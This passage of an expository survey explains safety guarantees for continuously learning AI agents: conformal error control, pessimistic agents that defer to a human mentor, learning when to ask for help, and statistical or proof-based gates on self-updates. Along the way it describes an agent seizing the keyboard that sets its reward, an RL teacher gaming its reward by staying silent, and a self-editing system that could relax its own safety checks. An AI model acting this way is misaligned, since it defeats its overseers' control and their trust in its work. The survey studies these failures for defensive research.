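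When α₁ is also 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. This is 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds, which is nearly useless, but less than 0.2 points after 100,000.

This proof is unusually well suited to continuously learning systems because it assumes nothing about the data or the quality of the forecasts. No update to the forecaster can invalidate it as long as the rule for widening the range stays in place, but someone has to find out after each round whether there was an error.

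Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, and it performed well on all of them. During the 2008 financial crisis, the ranges produced with a fixed α_t failed to cover the volatility of the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, but the adaptive method still worked.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data. Even a useless forecaster could meet it. For example, a forecaster that gave an infinitely wide range nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time would have an error rate of exactly 10%. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) discusses this kind of hedging. It also shows that low regret does not by itself produce the promised error rate against an adversary,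 so a developer who wants both has to check for each separately.

Ramalingam and colleagues extended the method to control the error rate within each of several groups, such as the invoices from each supplier. Without this, the agent could meet its overall target while getting almost all of one supplier's invoices wrong. But somebody has to define the groups beforehand, so the method doesn't separately control the error rate for an unforeseen kind of invoice.

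A long-run average may also come too late, because "averages cannot retire an incident that has already occurred" (Khosravi and Huo, 2026). *Conformal Selective Acting*, their paper, considers a hospital that keeps updating the weights of a medical language model. Under the hospital's contract, no more than 5% of the answers it releases from the model may, at any moment, have failed an automatic check, such as one on dosages.

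Their method releases an answer only if the model's confidence passes a threshold. For each possible threshold, the software keeps an imaginary stake and bets that answers released at that threshold fail less often than the contract allows. If they fail too often, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. A stake that grows this much is therefore good evidence that its threshold is safe. The method uses the most permissive threshold that has passed this test. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among released answers stays within the limit at all times, apart from a margin that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers.

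Khosravi and Huo tested this on 160 streams of questions arranged to be especially difficult. Adaptive conformal inference broke the limit in 135 of them, though it was not designed to meet a limit at every moment. The new method never broke the limit, but it released no answers in nine of the 16 settings. In five experiments where the model was actually learning, the new method again stayed within the limit and released at least half the answers. The 100 runs in these experiments replayed shuffled answers from only five learning histories, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent runs would.

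The stronger guarantee needs stronger assumptions. The model's confidence must reliably indicate which answers are more likely to fail, and safe thresholds must not change too much between scheduled restarts of the test. Khosravi and Huo state that the guarantee covers only what the automatic check detects. If the check looks only at dosages, it would miss an answer that gives the right dose of a drug the patient should not be taking.

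### Frequency and severity

Guarantees about error rates limit the number of mistakes but not how much they cost. Suppose two agents each pay 1,000 invoices and make ten mistakes. The first agent's mistakes cost €20 each. Nine of the second agent's mistakes also cost €20 each, but the tenth costs €50,000. Both have an error rate of 1%, so adaptive conformal inference would treat them identically if their mistakes came in the same rounds.

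Regret can account for the size of each loss, but the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If a decision can lose at most €5, a regret of 1,000 units over a million decisions comes to €5,000. If a single decision can empty the firm's bank account, the same theorem allows a thousand such losses, even though the firm would not survive one. Plaut and colleagues point out that ordinary online learning implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. They study what a learner can do without this assumption if it can ask a mentor for help.

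*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to controlling severity. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss among the worst outcomes. Over the worst 1%, for example, it is €20 for the first agent and €5,018 for the second. The paper's method keeps conditional value-at-risk below a chosen target for any sequence of data, apart from a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

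The researchers tested the method on toxic answers from a small language model, Llama 3.2-3B. A filter withheld answers that a classifier rated as too toxic, and the method kept adjusting the filter's threshold. The average toxicity of the worst 15% of outcomes stayed close to the target, even when the researchers made toxic answers more common over time. A fixed threshold chosen at the start was far stricter than necessary. The experiment was partly artificial because a second classifier stood in for human judges.

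A single disaster barely changes the average of the worst 15% of outcomes. In 1,000 rounds, that average covers 150 outcomes, so one maximum loss raises it by less than 1% of that maximum. A developer can choose a smaller fraction, but the guarantee then takes much longer to become useful. If the largest possible loss is 1, the constants in the proof imply that the margin falls to 0.1 after roughly 25,000 rounds for the worst 15%, and after more than 600 million for the worst 1%. These are worst-case figures, and the method may work sooner in practice. It also requires a safe fallback, such as giving no answer, and a known maximum loss.

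Unlike a test, all these guarantees cover unforeseen situations, but they limit only how often mistakes happen or how much damage they do on average. Something else has to limit the damage from a single mistake. Suppose the engineering firm makes 12,000 payments a year, its agent gets at most 1% of them wrong, and the accounting program blocks any payment above €500 that nobody has approved. The agent's mistakes on unapproved payments can then cost at most 120 × €500, or €60,000 a year, whatever causes them.

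The accounting program sets the €500 limit in this calculation, and learning from small mistakes would never reveal that the limit had stopped applying. If the agent spends money through a web shop instead, its error rate may stay the same, but a single mistake can then cost as much as the firm's card limit.

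## Can a learner avoid an irreversible mistake that nobody foresaw?

If the office agent's web shop card had no limit, a single order could bankrupt the engineering firm, and later good decisions could not make up for it. For a mistake like this, the important figure is the chance that it ever happens. A low average risk per decision is not enough, because even a one-in-a-million chance of ruin per decision becomes about a 63% chance of ruin over a million decisions.

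Steady improvement may not be enough either. Suppose the chance of ruin at decision t is 1/(100 + t), so that it starts at about 1% and keeps falling. The average chance per decision tends to zero, which would satisfy an ordinary regret bound. But the chance of surviving T decisions is 100/(100 + T), which falls to 1% after 9,900 decisions. If the chance of ruin were 1/(100 + t)² instead, the total risk would stay below 1% forever. The learner has to become safer quickly enough that the chances of ruin at all future decisions add up to a small total, without ever experiencing the disaster.

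A learner can't avoid an unforeseen irreversible mistake through trial and error alone. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which an agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. Without the usual assumption that every error can be repaired, the agent needs outside information, such as prior knowledge of what is safe or help from a mentor (a trusted human or policy that it can ask to choose an action).

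### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent for this situation. It receives rewards between 0 and 1, and at every step it does the following:

1. It updates its beliefs. The agent has a list of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history so far and the latest action. Each model has a weight, which is the probability that it is the true one, and the agent revises the weights by Bayes' rule.
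2. It selects the leading models, starting with the most probable and adding more until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share, β. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic".
3. It makes a plan. For each possible policy, it finds the lowest expected future reward in any of the leading models. It then picks the policy for which this worst case is best.
4. It decides whether to defer. The agent also has a weighted list of mentor-models, which predict what the mentor would do. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward X that such a mentor would earn in such a world. If X exceeds the worst-case reward Y of the agent's own plan by more than a random positive amount Z, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever Y is zero.

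In symbols, with M_β for the leading models and V(π, ν) for the expected future reward of policy π in world-model ν, the third step picks the π that maximises

min V(π, ν) over all ν in M_β

Suppose the office agent worked like this when the cleaning company's tripled invoice arrived. In its first world-model, which has a weight of 60%, the company has raised its price, and paying is worth 0.9. In the second, which has a weight of 30%, the company has made a mistake, and paying is worth 0.3. In the third, which has a weight of 10%, a criminal sent the invoice as part of a fraud that would ruin the firm, so paying is worth 0. Leaving the invoice unpaid is worth 0.5 in all three.

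An agent that maximised its average reward would pay the invoice, because paying earns 0.63 on average. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent has to consider all three models, since the first two cover only 90% of the probability. Paying earns 0 in the worst case, so the agent plans to leave the invoice alone. It may instead defer to the accountant. If the accountant would phone the company and earn 0.8 in the world-model drawn, and Z is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with a probability of 15%.

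### The precedent theorem

Cohen and Hutter proved three results, assuming that the true world is among the agent's world-models and the true mentor is among its mentor-models. The first is that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. The second is that the probability of the agent deferring to the mentor tends to zero. The third, the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem, concerns events that have never happened before.

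Let E be any event that a computer could recognise from the history so far and the latest action, within certain limits on time and memory. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never take an action that makes E happen for the first time. If E does happen for the first time, the mentor will have chosen the action that caused it. The designers do not need to know what E is, whereas a backup controller needs somebody to say which states are unsafe.

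For any event E, the proof uses a pessimistic world-model that matches the true world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, this model and the true model make the same predictions, so if the pessimistic model starts with c times the true model's weight, evidence leaves that ratio unchanged. When β is high enough, the pessimistic model is always among the leading models. Any plan that would cause E immediately then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent picks another plan or, if every plan has that worst case, defers to the mentor.

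Nobody has to write these doubles. If the model class contains every world-model that a program can compute within the chosen limits, it already contains a double for every event the theorem covers. The agent's hypotheses then include a world in which ordering from a web shop for the first time ends everything, and another for each disaster that nobody has imagined.

The true model may lose weight through bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/k of its initial weight is at most 1/k. If w is that initial weight, the theorem follows:

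chance that the agent causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β)/(c · w)

This can require extreme pessimism. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 1% and the double with a thousandth of that. To keep the chance below 1%, β must be at least 0.9999999. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a limit of 5,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period in which the mentor makes every decision could make w quite large. It would not raise c, though, because nothing in that period can distinguish the double from the true model.

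Cohen's forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), which shares the paper's title, adds that more complicated events require a higher β, but that less pessimism may be enough for some important cases. Suppose an agent has two theories about its rewards, one that they depend on its operators' satisfaction and the other that they depend on the keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that gives the second theory enough weight might try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that takes both theories seriously would expect this to displease the operators, so the worst case for seizing the keyboard is poor. The post presents this as an intuition, not a proof.

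### What the pessimism costs

The theorem applies to welcome events as well as disasters. The first order from a cheaper supplier is also unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave that order to the accountant. Yet the agent does more than copy its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

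The protection against an event also ends once it has happened. After the accountant has paid one invoice without looking at it, the theorem no longer guarantees protection against the agent doing the same. A narrower event, such as paying an invoice above €10,000 without looking at it, might still be unprecedented and so still be protected against.

Delayed harm is harder to cover. The theorem defines an event as something that happens the moment the agent acts. "The agent sends an email that will probably bankrupt the firm within a year" can count as an event, but recognising it may take far more computation than recognising a bankruptcy. It may therefore fall outside the class of events that the theorem covers, even if bankruptcy is inside.

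The agent's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Cohen and Hutter suggest including practically every world that a program could simulate in the model class, so that it is safe to assume the true world is in it. No computer could carry out the four steps with such a class. The agent can run only when the class is very simple, which makes the assumption much less plausible. The forum post suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model that fits all past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan.

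In a comment on michaelcohen's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called it an underrated point that, in a sense, preventing extinction only requires AI systems not to do wild, high-impact things in new situations. But Shah doubted that one method could be safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and still useful enough to replace other kinds of AI, since an agent with a high β might always defer. The second result rules out deferring forever, because the probability of deferring tends to zero. However, it puts no limit on how long this takes, so an engineering firm could wait indefinitely for its agent to start work.

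### Learning when to ask

In their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues wanted a guarantee that did not depend on Bayesian beliefs about the whole world. In each round, their agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it the right action, or at least the action the mentor would take. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in that round, provided that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs:

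μ(x₁, y₁) × μ(x₂, y₂) × … × μ(x_T, y_T)

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's product. The aim is for total regret, not just average regret, to tend to zero as T grows. The agent never observes a payoff, because nobody can observe how close an uneventful day came to disaster, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

Asking the mentor about one situation is useful only if the answer carries over to others. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about this local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

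|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. In other words, an action that the mentor chose in a similar situation is nearly as safe here as the mentor's action for this one.

Even with this assumption, the first theorem is negative. If the share of rounds in which an agent asks for help tends to zero, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe tends to one, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and knowing which one is safe in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section, where its risk is 1 in 20,000 if L = 1.

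If the agent faces a million situations and asks about 1,000 of them, it will learn nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections. It can only guess in those sections, so on average it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. No single mistake is very dangerous, and the average risk is 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The second theorem avoids this result by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows and that is learnable in the ordinary sense, with a finite Littlestone dimension. (A weaker condition is enough if nature, rather than an adversary, picks the exact situations.) The accountant's limit in whole cents, for instance, belongs to such a class. The agent runs an ordinary online learning method that gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor, and it occasionally asks for help at random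 to keep those weights accurate. It also asks whenever the situation is unfamiliar, meaning that the mentor has never chosen the proposed action in any situation within a certain distance of the current one.

The online learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the danger of each one. If a single number describes each situation, and we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent using the improved 2025 version makes about 100 mistakes in 100 million situations. Each mistake adds a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, so the total added risk is about 1%. The agent asks for help about a million times, or in 1% of situations.

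Under the theorem, the risk of catastrophe is lower for longer runs. An agent that will face more situations uses a stricter standard of familiarity from the start, which more than offsets the extra opportunities to fail. Within a single run, the chance that a catastrophe has already happened can still only grow as the run goes on.

Real situations usually need more than one number to describe them, and the guarantee then weakens rapidly. If n is the number of features, the share of rounds with a question falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), again without the constants:

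| Features (n) | Share of rounds with a question, over a million rounds | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The added chance of catastrophe falls at about the same rate. At 100 decisions a day, an office agent that judged invoices by two features would need about 27 million years to get it down to 1%. These are worst-case figures, and Plaut and colleagues expect that examples collected beforehand could improve them considerably. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

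Their 2025 paper also extends the guarantee to actions that permanently change what happens next. Regret now compares the total reward the agent earns with the total the mentor would have earned by acting independently from the same starting point. If the agent drives away the firm's cheapest supplier with a rude email, and the accountant would not have, the loss counts in every later round. Plaut and colleagues proved that the regret per round and the rate of asking still both tend to zero.

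The main step in the proof treats each small chance of ending up in a worse situation than the mentor would have as a risk of catastrophe. The sum of these chances tends to zero, and a mistake can lose at most T rounds of reward, so the total loss grows more slowly than T. Earlier guarantees assumed a finite number of possible situations, so that an agent could eventually ask about every one. The newer result is more relevant to a firm's correspondence, where no two months are identical, but it is also much slower.

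### How the unforeseen comes back

The precedent theorem protects against some unknown unknowns, but not against a hazard that the agent's models cannot represent. A practical version of the agent might have a thousand world-models. If none distinguishes paying through the accounting program from paying through a web shop, the worst case is the same for both, and raising β makes no difference.

Plaut and colleagues object to Bayesian methods in general because the prior must include the true world, or something close to it, and the agent must be able to compute with it. Their own method has a similar weakness, because the agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. Suppose the agent considers only rules that query invoices above some amount, while the accountant also checks whether the bank details have changed. No rule in the class matches the accountant's policy, so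 the limit on the number of mistakes no longer holds. The distance rule might still save the firm if the bank details count towards the distance.

Both guarantees also assume that the learning procedure stays fixed. The pessimistic agent changes its beliefs but never lowers β, and the other agent never relaxes its standard of familiarity. A continuously learning system that edits its own code could do either, unless its developer prevents it from editing those parts.

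A learner can also make an irreversible mistake in a situation that looks familiar but isn't. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray, where one of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as nearly the same. They reply that a better description of the X-rays would place the two cases far apart, and that the agent only needs to measure distances, without knowing the description behind them. This still requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. In April, the office agent treated a tripled invoice from the cleaning company as a routine one. If its measure of distance had ignored the amount, it would have had no reason to ask about the invoice.

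In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) observed this problem in the video game CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, and tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent had learned to run to the right and often jumped over the coin. During the tests, the agent could ask for help from a second agent trained on the new levels. In one set of methods, the first agent asked when it was unsure which action to take.

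Asking for help improved the agent's results, but these methods mostly prompted it to ask at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the wrong place. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than these methods, and about as well as using a separate program to detect unusual scenes.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further systems on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The one given the raw image had the agent ask 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal representation of the scene had it ask less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. Apparently the agent's internal state did not represent the coin, because the agent could succeed in training without detecting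 it. This was a small agent in a simple game, and a large language model represents far more of its input. But any learner may ignore whatever has made no difference to its rewards so far, which may include an unforeseen hazard.

The mentor may also fail to see the danger. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. If the accountant has a 5% chance of falling for a fraud that ruins the firm, an agent with no regret has the same 5% chance. They suggest that it may be better to do without an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

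Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out unprompted because it is complicated. In their design, therefore, the mentor chooses the action rather than judging the agent's proposals. In many office tools, by contrast, the agent proposes a payment and a person approves it. An accountant might approve an elaborate scheme for saving on fees that no accountant would have invented, and the theorem does not cover that case.

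Both theories also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, but people change. As the agent asks less often, the accountant gets less practice, and the remaining questions are about the strangest cases.

### Practical versions

Developers already use a simple form of the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do". When they train a language model with reinforcement learning, they usually penalise it for moving away from a base model that predicts human text. The penalty depends on the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the trained model's outputs give, on average, that they did not come from the base model.

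Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that this can fail even if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of trustworthy people. After an unprecedented event, the imitator's data doesn't settle what people would do, so it must assign some probability to every simple course of action, which may include maximising reward. The trained agent can then switch to that behaviour with only a small, one-off increase in KL divergence. The upper limit on this increase does not depend directly on how much human data the imitator has seen. More data only makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, and the researchers proved that this difficulty grows extremely slowly.

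The paper also reports a modest experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a loose enough limit on the divergence, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. Most of the divergence occurred at the start and almost none afterwards. Another model compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher better 88.7% of the time. The models were too weak to test the whole theory, but the agent did exploit the imitator's tendency to rate simple behaviour as plausible.

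Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it. Suppose one hypothesis is that the accountant would pay an invoice with probability 70% and query it with probability 30%, while another gives probabilities of 20% and 80%. The imitator pays with probability 20%, queries with probability 30%, and asks for help with the remaining 50%. If the true description of the accountant is among the leading hypotheses, the imitator is never more likely than the accountant to take any given action, so it never does anything the accountant would never do.

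Nobody has found a workable approximation of this imitator for large models. An obvious candidate is to train several models and use the most cautious prediction. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. Several copies of one language model, trained on much the same text, would probably miss the same things. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far an agent can surpass people.

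A narrower kind of pessimism is already practical. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adjusts the model that scores a language model's answers during training, making it less likely to overrate them. Language models trained with the adjusted scores did better without a KL penalty than with one, although they needed the penalty when trained with ordinary scores. The method reduces one known training failure but offers no guarantee about unprecedented events.

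The easiest way to get a language model to quit when it is unsure is to instruct it to. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 risky tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. The users' requests were harmless but left out something important. In one condition, the instructions required the models to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information. A separate model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table gives four of the results, without and with the instruction.

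| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, safety rose by an average of 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17, which suggests that models tend to continue unless firmly told to quit. The instruction is well worth adding, but it does not guarantee safety, because a model can quit only over a danger it notices. Claude 4 Sonnet quit often, but its helpfulness fell little, partly because it had not been very helpful on these tasks to begin with. The study also does not show how often it would quit ordinary tasks.

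Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, found that an agent can recognise that it is uncertain and still take the wrong next step. Their standard, which resembles Cohen and Hutter's worst case, is that an agent should act if some action is acceptable under every reading of the request, and ask if each reading allows an action but no single action suits them all. If the request is impossible, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to it.

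Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, tried to train this judgement directly. At 1,036 points in simulated tasks, they carried out every action available to the agent, including handing over to a person. They recorded 3,115 outcomes, and their measurements included irreversible errors. A controller that learned to rank the actions chose slightly better than one that only predicted their value, by 0.03 on the researchers' scale. They could collect such data because a simulation can be restarted after a disaster, but the controller learns only about the disasters that the simulation contains.

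## Can updates be checked, or their effects contained, before harm is done?

Asking a mentor makes individual decisions safer, but a continuously learning system also needs protection against bad updates. A developer can check each update before it takes effect, or assume that some bad updates will get through and limit their effects. Rice's theorem rules out an automatic check that judges every possible update correctly. A check with a small chance of error may not be good enough either, because the system keeps proposing updates and the chance of at least one error grows.

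### Two conditions for a gate

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, by Arsenios Scrivens, proposes two conditions for a gate that faces an endless series of updates. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth update if that update is unsafe, and let aₙ be the chance that it accepts the update if it is safe. The conditions are

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

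a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite

The first condition limits the total risk. If it holds and the gate's errors are independent, the gate has some chance of never accepting an unsafe update, provided that no single δₙ equals 1. A gate that wrongly accepts one unsafe update in 10,000 fails the condition, because the sum grows by 0.0001 with every update, without limit. The second condition excludes gates that stay safe by rejecting everything.

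The two conditions conflict if safe and unsafe updates can look alike. Suppose the gate takes some measurements x of each update and accepts it if x falls in a set A. Let p(x) be the probability density of the measurements for safe updates and q(x) the density for unsafe ones, and assume that unsafe updates can occur wherever safe ones do. Then

a = ∫_A p(x) dx = ∫_A [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals of products, gives for any α greater than 1

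a ≤ (∫ [p(x)/q(x)]^α · q(x) dx)^(1/α) · (∫_A q(x) dx)^(1 − 1/α)

The last integral is δ, the chance of accepting an unsafe update. The first factor depends only on how different the two kinds of update look, so no choice of A can change it. If we call it C and write β for 1 − 1/α, the result is

a ≤ C · δ^β

A gate therefore can't make δ very small without making a small too. If δₙ falls like 1/n², then aₙ can be at most C/n^(2β), so the sum of the aₙ is finite for any β above ½. In general, the two conditions are incompatible if δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, and C is finite for some α above p/(p − 1). A gate that keeps its risk within such a schedule will, on average, accept only a finite number of improvements, so the system eventually stops learning in effect.

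The impossibility result has an exception when risk falls more slowly. For example, the terms 1/(n · (ln n)²) have a finite sum, but raising each to a power β below 1 makes the sum infinite, so the bound no longer implies that the aₙ have a finite sum. Scrivens accepts that the best possible gate might then meet both conditions. It does if the measurements follow bell curves. But the improvements arrive so slowly that this would be of little use to a developer, who cares about the next thousand updates.

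### A million updates

Scrivens calculates the most that such a gate can achieve for a fixed number of updates. Suppose it measures a single score, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0 for unsafe updates and 1 for safe ones. The system proposes a million updates, and the δₙ may add up to 1. The best policy spreads this budget evenly, which allows the gate to accept one unsafe update in a million.

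The gate must then reject every score below about 4.75, because one unsafe update in a million scores higher than that. But 4.75 is also 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe update, and only about 87 safe updates in a million score that high. So even if all million updates were improvements, the gate would accept about 87 of them. If Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z, the formula for N updates, a total budget B and a separation Δ is

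N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

For 10,000 updates, the limit is about 33. A hundred times as many updates therefore yield fewer than three times as many improvements.

A budget of 1 is not even strict, because if all million updates were unsafe, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one. On the other hand, a system that updates every five hours, as Cursor's can, would take 570 years to reach a million updates. In one year, the same formula would allow it about 21 improvements out of 1,750 updates.

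The number of improvements the formula allows depends heavily on the separation. At a separation of 2, the formula allows about 2,950 improvements in a million updates. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, measured separations of 0.059 to 0.091 in three simulated robots, which would allow fewer than two improvements in a million updates.

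The same paper tested 18 gates on a small neural network that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. One gate accepted 42% of the safe updates and 37% of the unsafe ones. Another, which Scrivens retrained as the system changed, soon rejected everything. These gates judged each update from the network's weights or summaries of them, which is much harder than judging it from the robot's movements. When Scrivens let one type of gate run full simulations, it accepted many improvements and no unsafe updates. Giving a gate better evidence seems to help more than improving its design.

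### More evidence for each update

The limit of 87 assumes that the gate has equally good evidence about every update. A gate could instead run more tests as its standard gets stricter. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) develops a gate of this kind. The gate is based on Jürgen Schmidhuber's older Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change will be useful. Such proofs are rarely available for systems that learn from noisy data, so the new gate uses statistical tests instead.

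Their gate compares each proposed version with the current one on fresh test cases. It gives the kth comparison its own permitted chance of error, for example

ε_k = 0.05/(k(k + 1))

These terms add up to 5%. The chance that the gate ever accepts a version that is no better than the current one is therefore at most 5%, however long the system runs. If the true improvement is μ, and η is the acceptable chance of missing it, a simple version of the test needs no more than about

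(2/μ²) · (√ln(1/ε_k) + √ln(1/η))²

test cases. For an improvement of five percentage points and a 10% chance of missing it, this comes to about 9,500 cases for the first comparison, 25,000 for the thousandth and 40,000 for the millionth. The gate can keep accepting improvements because the extra tests increase the separation between good and bad updates, and the number of tests grows only slowly.

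A large AI company could run 40,000 test cases per update, but the engineering firm does not have that many invoices. Smaller improvements take far more cases to confirm, and an improvement of half a percentage point takes 100 times as many. The guarantee assumes that the cases resemble real use, that the definition of the score never changes, and that no update can alter the gate or its record of how much of the 5% it has used. In the paper's demonstration on a neural network, the gate has so far been tested on two proposed updates, accepting one and rejecting the other.

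The certified score is also an average, so it can rise while one harm becomes more common. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a gate for personal agents with a similar weakness. The gate compares the worst category of risk before and after an update, so another category can get worse without affecting the result. Suppose the office agent leaks private information in 5% of tests and makes a wrong payment in 1%. An update that raised wrong payments to 4% could pass this comparison, although the gate's separate veto on severe cases might still stop it. The gate also relies on simple estimates without a statistical guarantee.

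An accepted update can make its own test results out of date. For instance, if the office agent starts answering suppliers faster, they may send it more complicated requests. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on Wu and colleagues' method and corrects the test for such shifts. If the test is inconclusive, its gate keeps the current version, possibly forever. According to Wu and colleagues, the combined system still lacks a proof of safety.

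### Gates that rely on proof

A gate can avoid the trade-off altogether if it knows of a region that contains no unsafe updates. Scrivens describes one for the robot that steers around obstacles. The developer thoroughly checks a version with weights θ₀ and finds its safety margin m, which is the closest the robot comes to an obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios. The developer also needs a number L such that changing the weights from θ₀ to θ moves the robot's path by at most L · ‖θ − θ₀‖. The gate accepts the new version whenever

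‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L

The path then moves by less than L · (m/L) = m, so the robot can't reach an obstacle in any of those scenarios. The accepted versions form a ball of radius m/L around θ₀. In one experiment, Scrivens found a margin of 0.326 and a conservative L of 44.57, so the radius was 0.0073. The gate accepted 500 updates in a row, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation.

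The gate is exempt from the earlier limit only because the overlap assumption fails inside the ball, where safe updates occur and unsafe ones never do. Scrivens presents this as showing that verification is better than classification, but a classifier that measured the distance from θ₀ could apply the same rule.

The comparison of the two approaches also overstates the ball's advantage. In the theory paper's comparison, the ball accepts about 500,000 of the million updates and a classifier accepts 87. The first figure assumes that half the updates are small enough to fall inside the ball. To fall inside it for the robot's network, updates had to be about 30 times smaller than those Scrivens used for the classifiers. When tested on updates of the classifiers' size, the ball gate accepted none.

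*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* includes a test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Scrivens fine-tuned 147,456 added weights and counted the model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, while eight of 100 outside it were unsafe. The gate accepted an estimated 35% of safe changes.

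This is much weaker evidence than the proof for the robot. By the 3/n rule, 50 successes show only that the failure rate is probably below 6%. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five, but real training does not move in random directions, and the model might change faster in the direction it does move. Scrivens acknowledges that the guarantee for GPT-2 depends on this estimate. The paper also gives a formula for L that needs no such estimate, but Scrivens calculates that the resulting ball has room for only three or four training steps with a model like GPT-2, and about two with a model of 7 billion weights. Low perplexity is also weak evidence of safety, because a model can predict text very well and still explain how to build a bomb.

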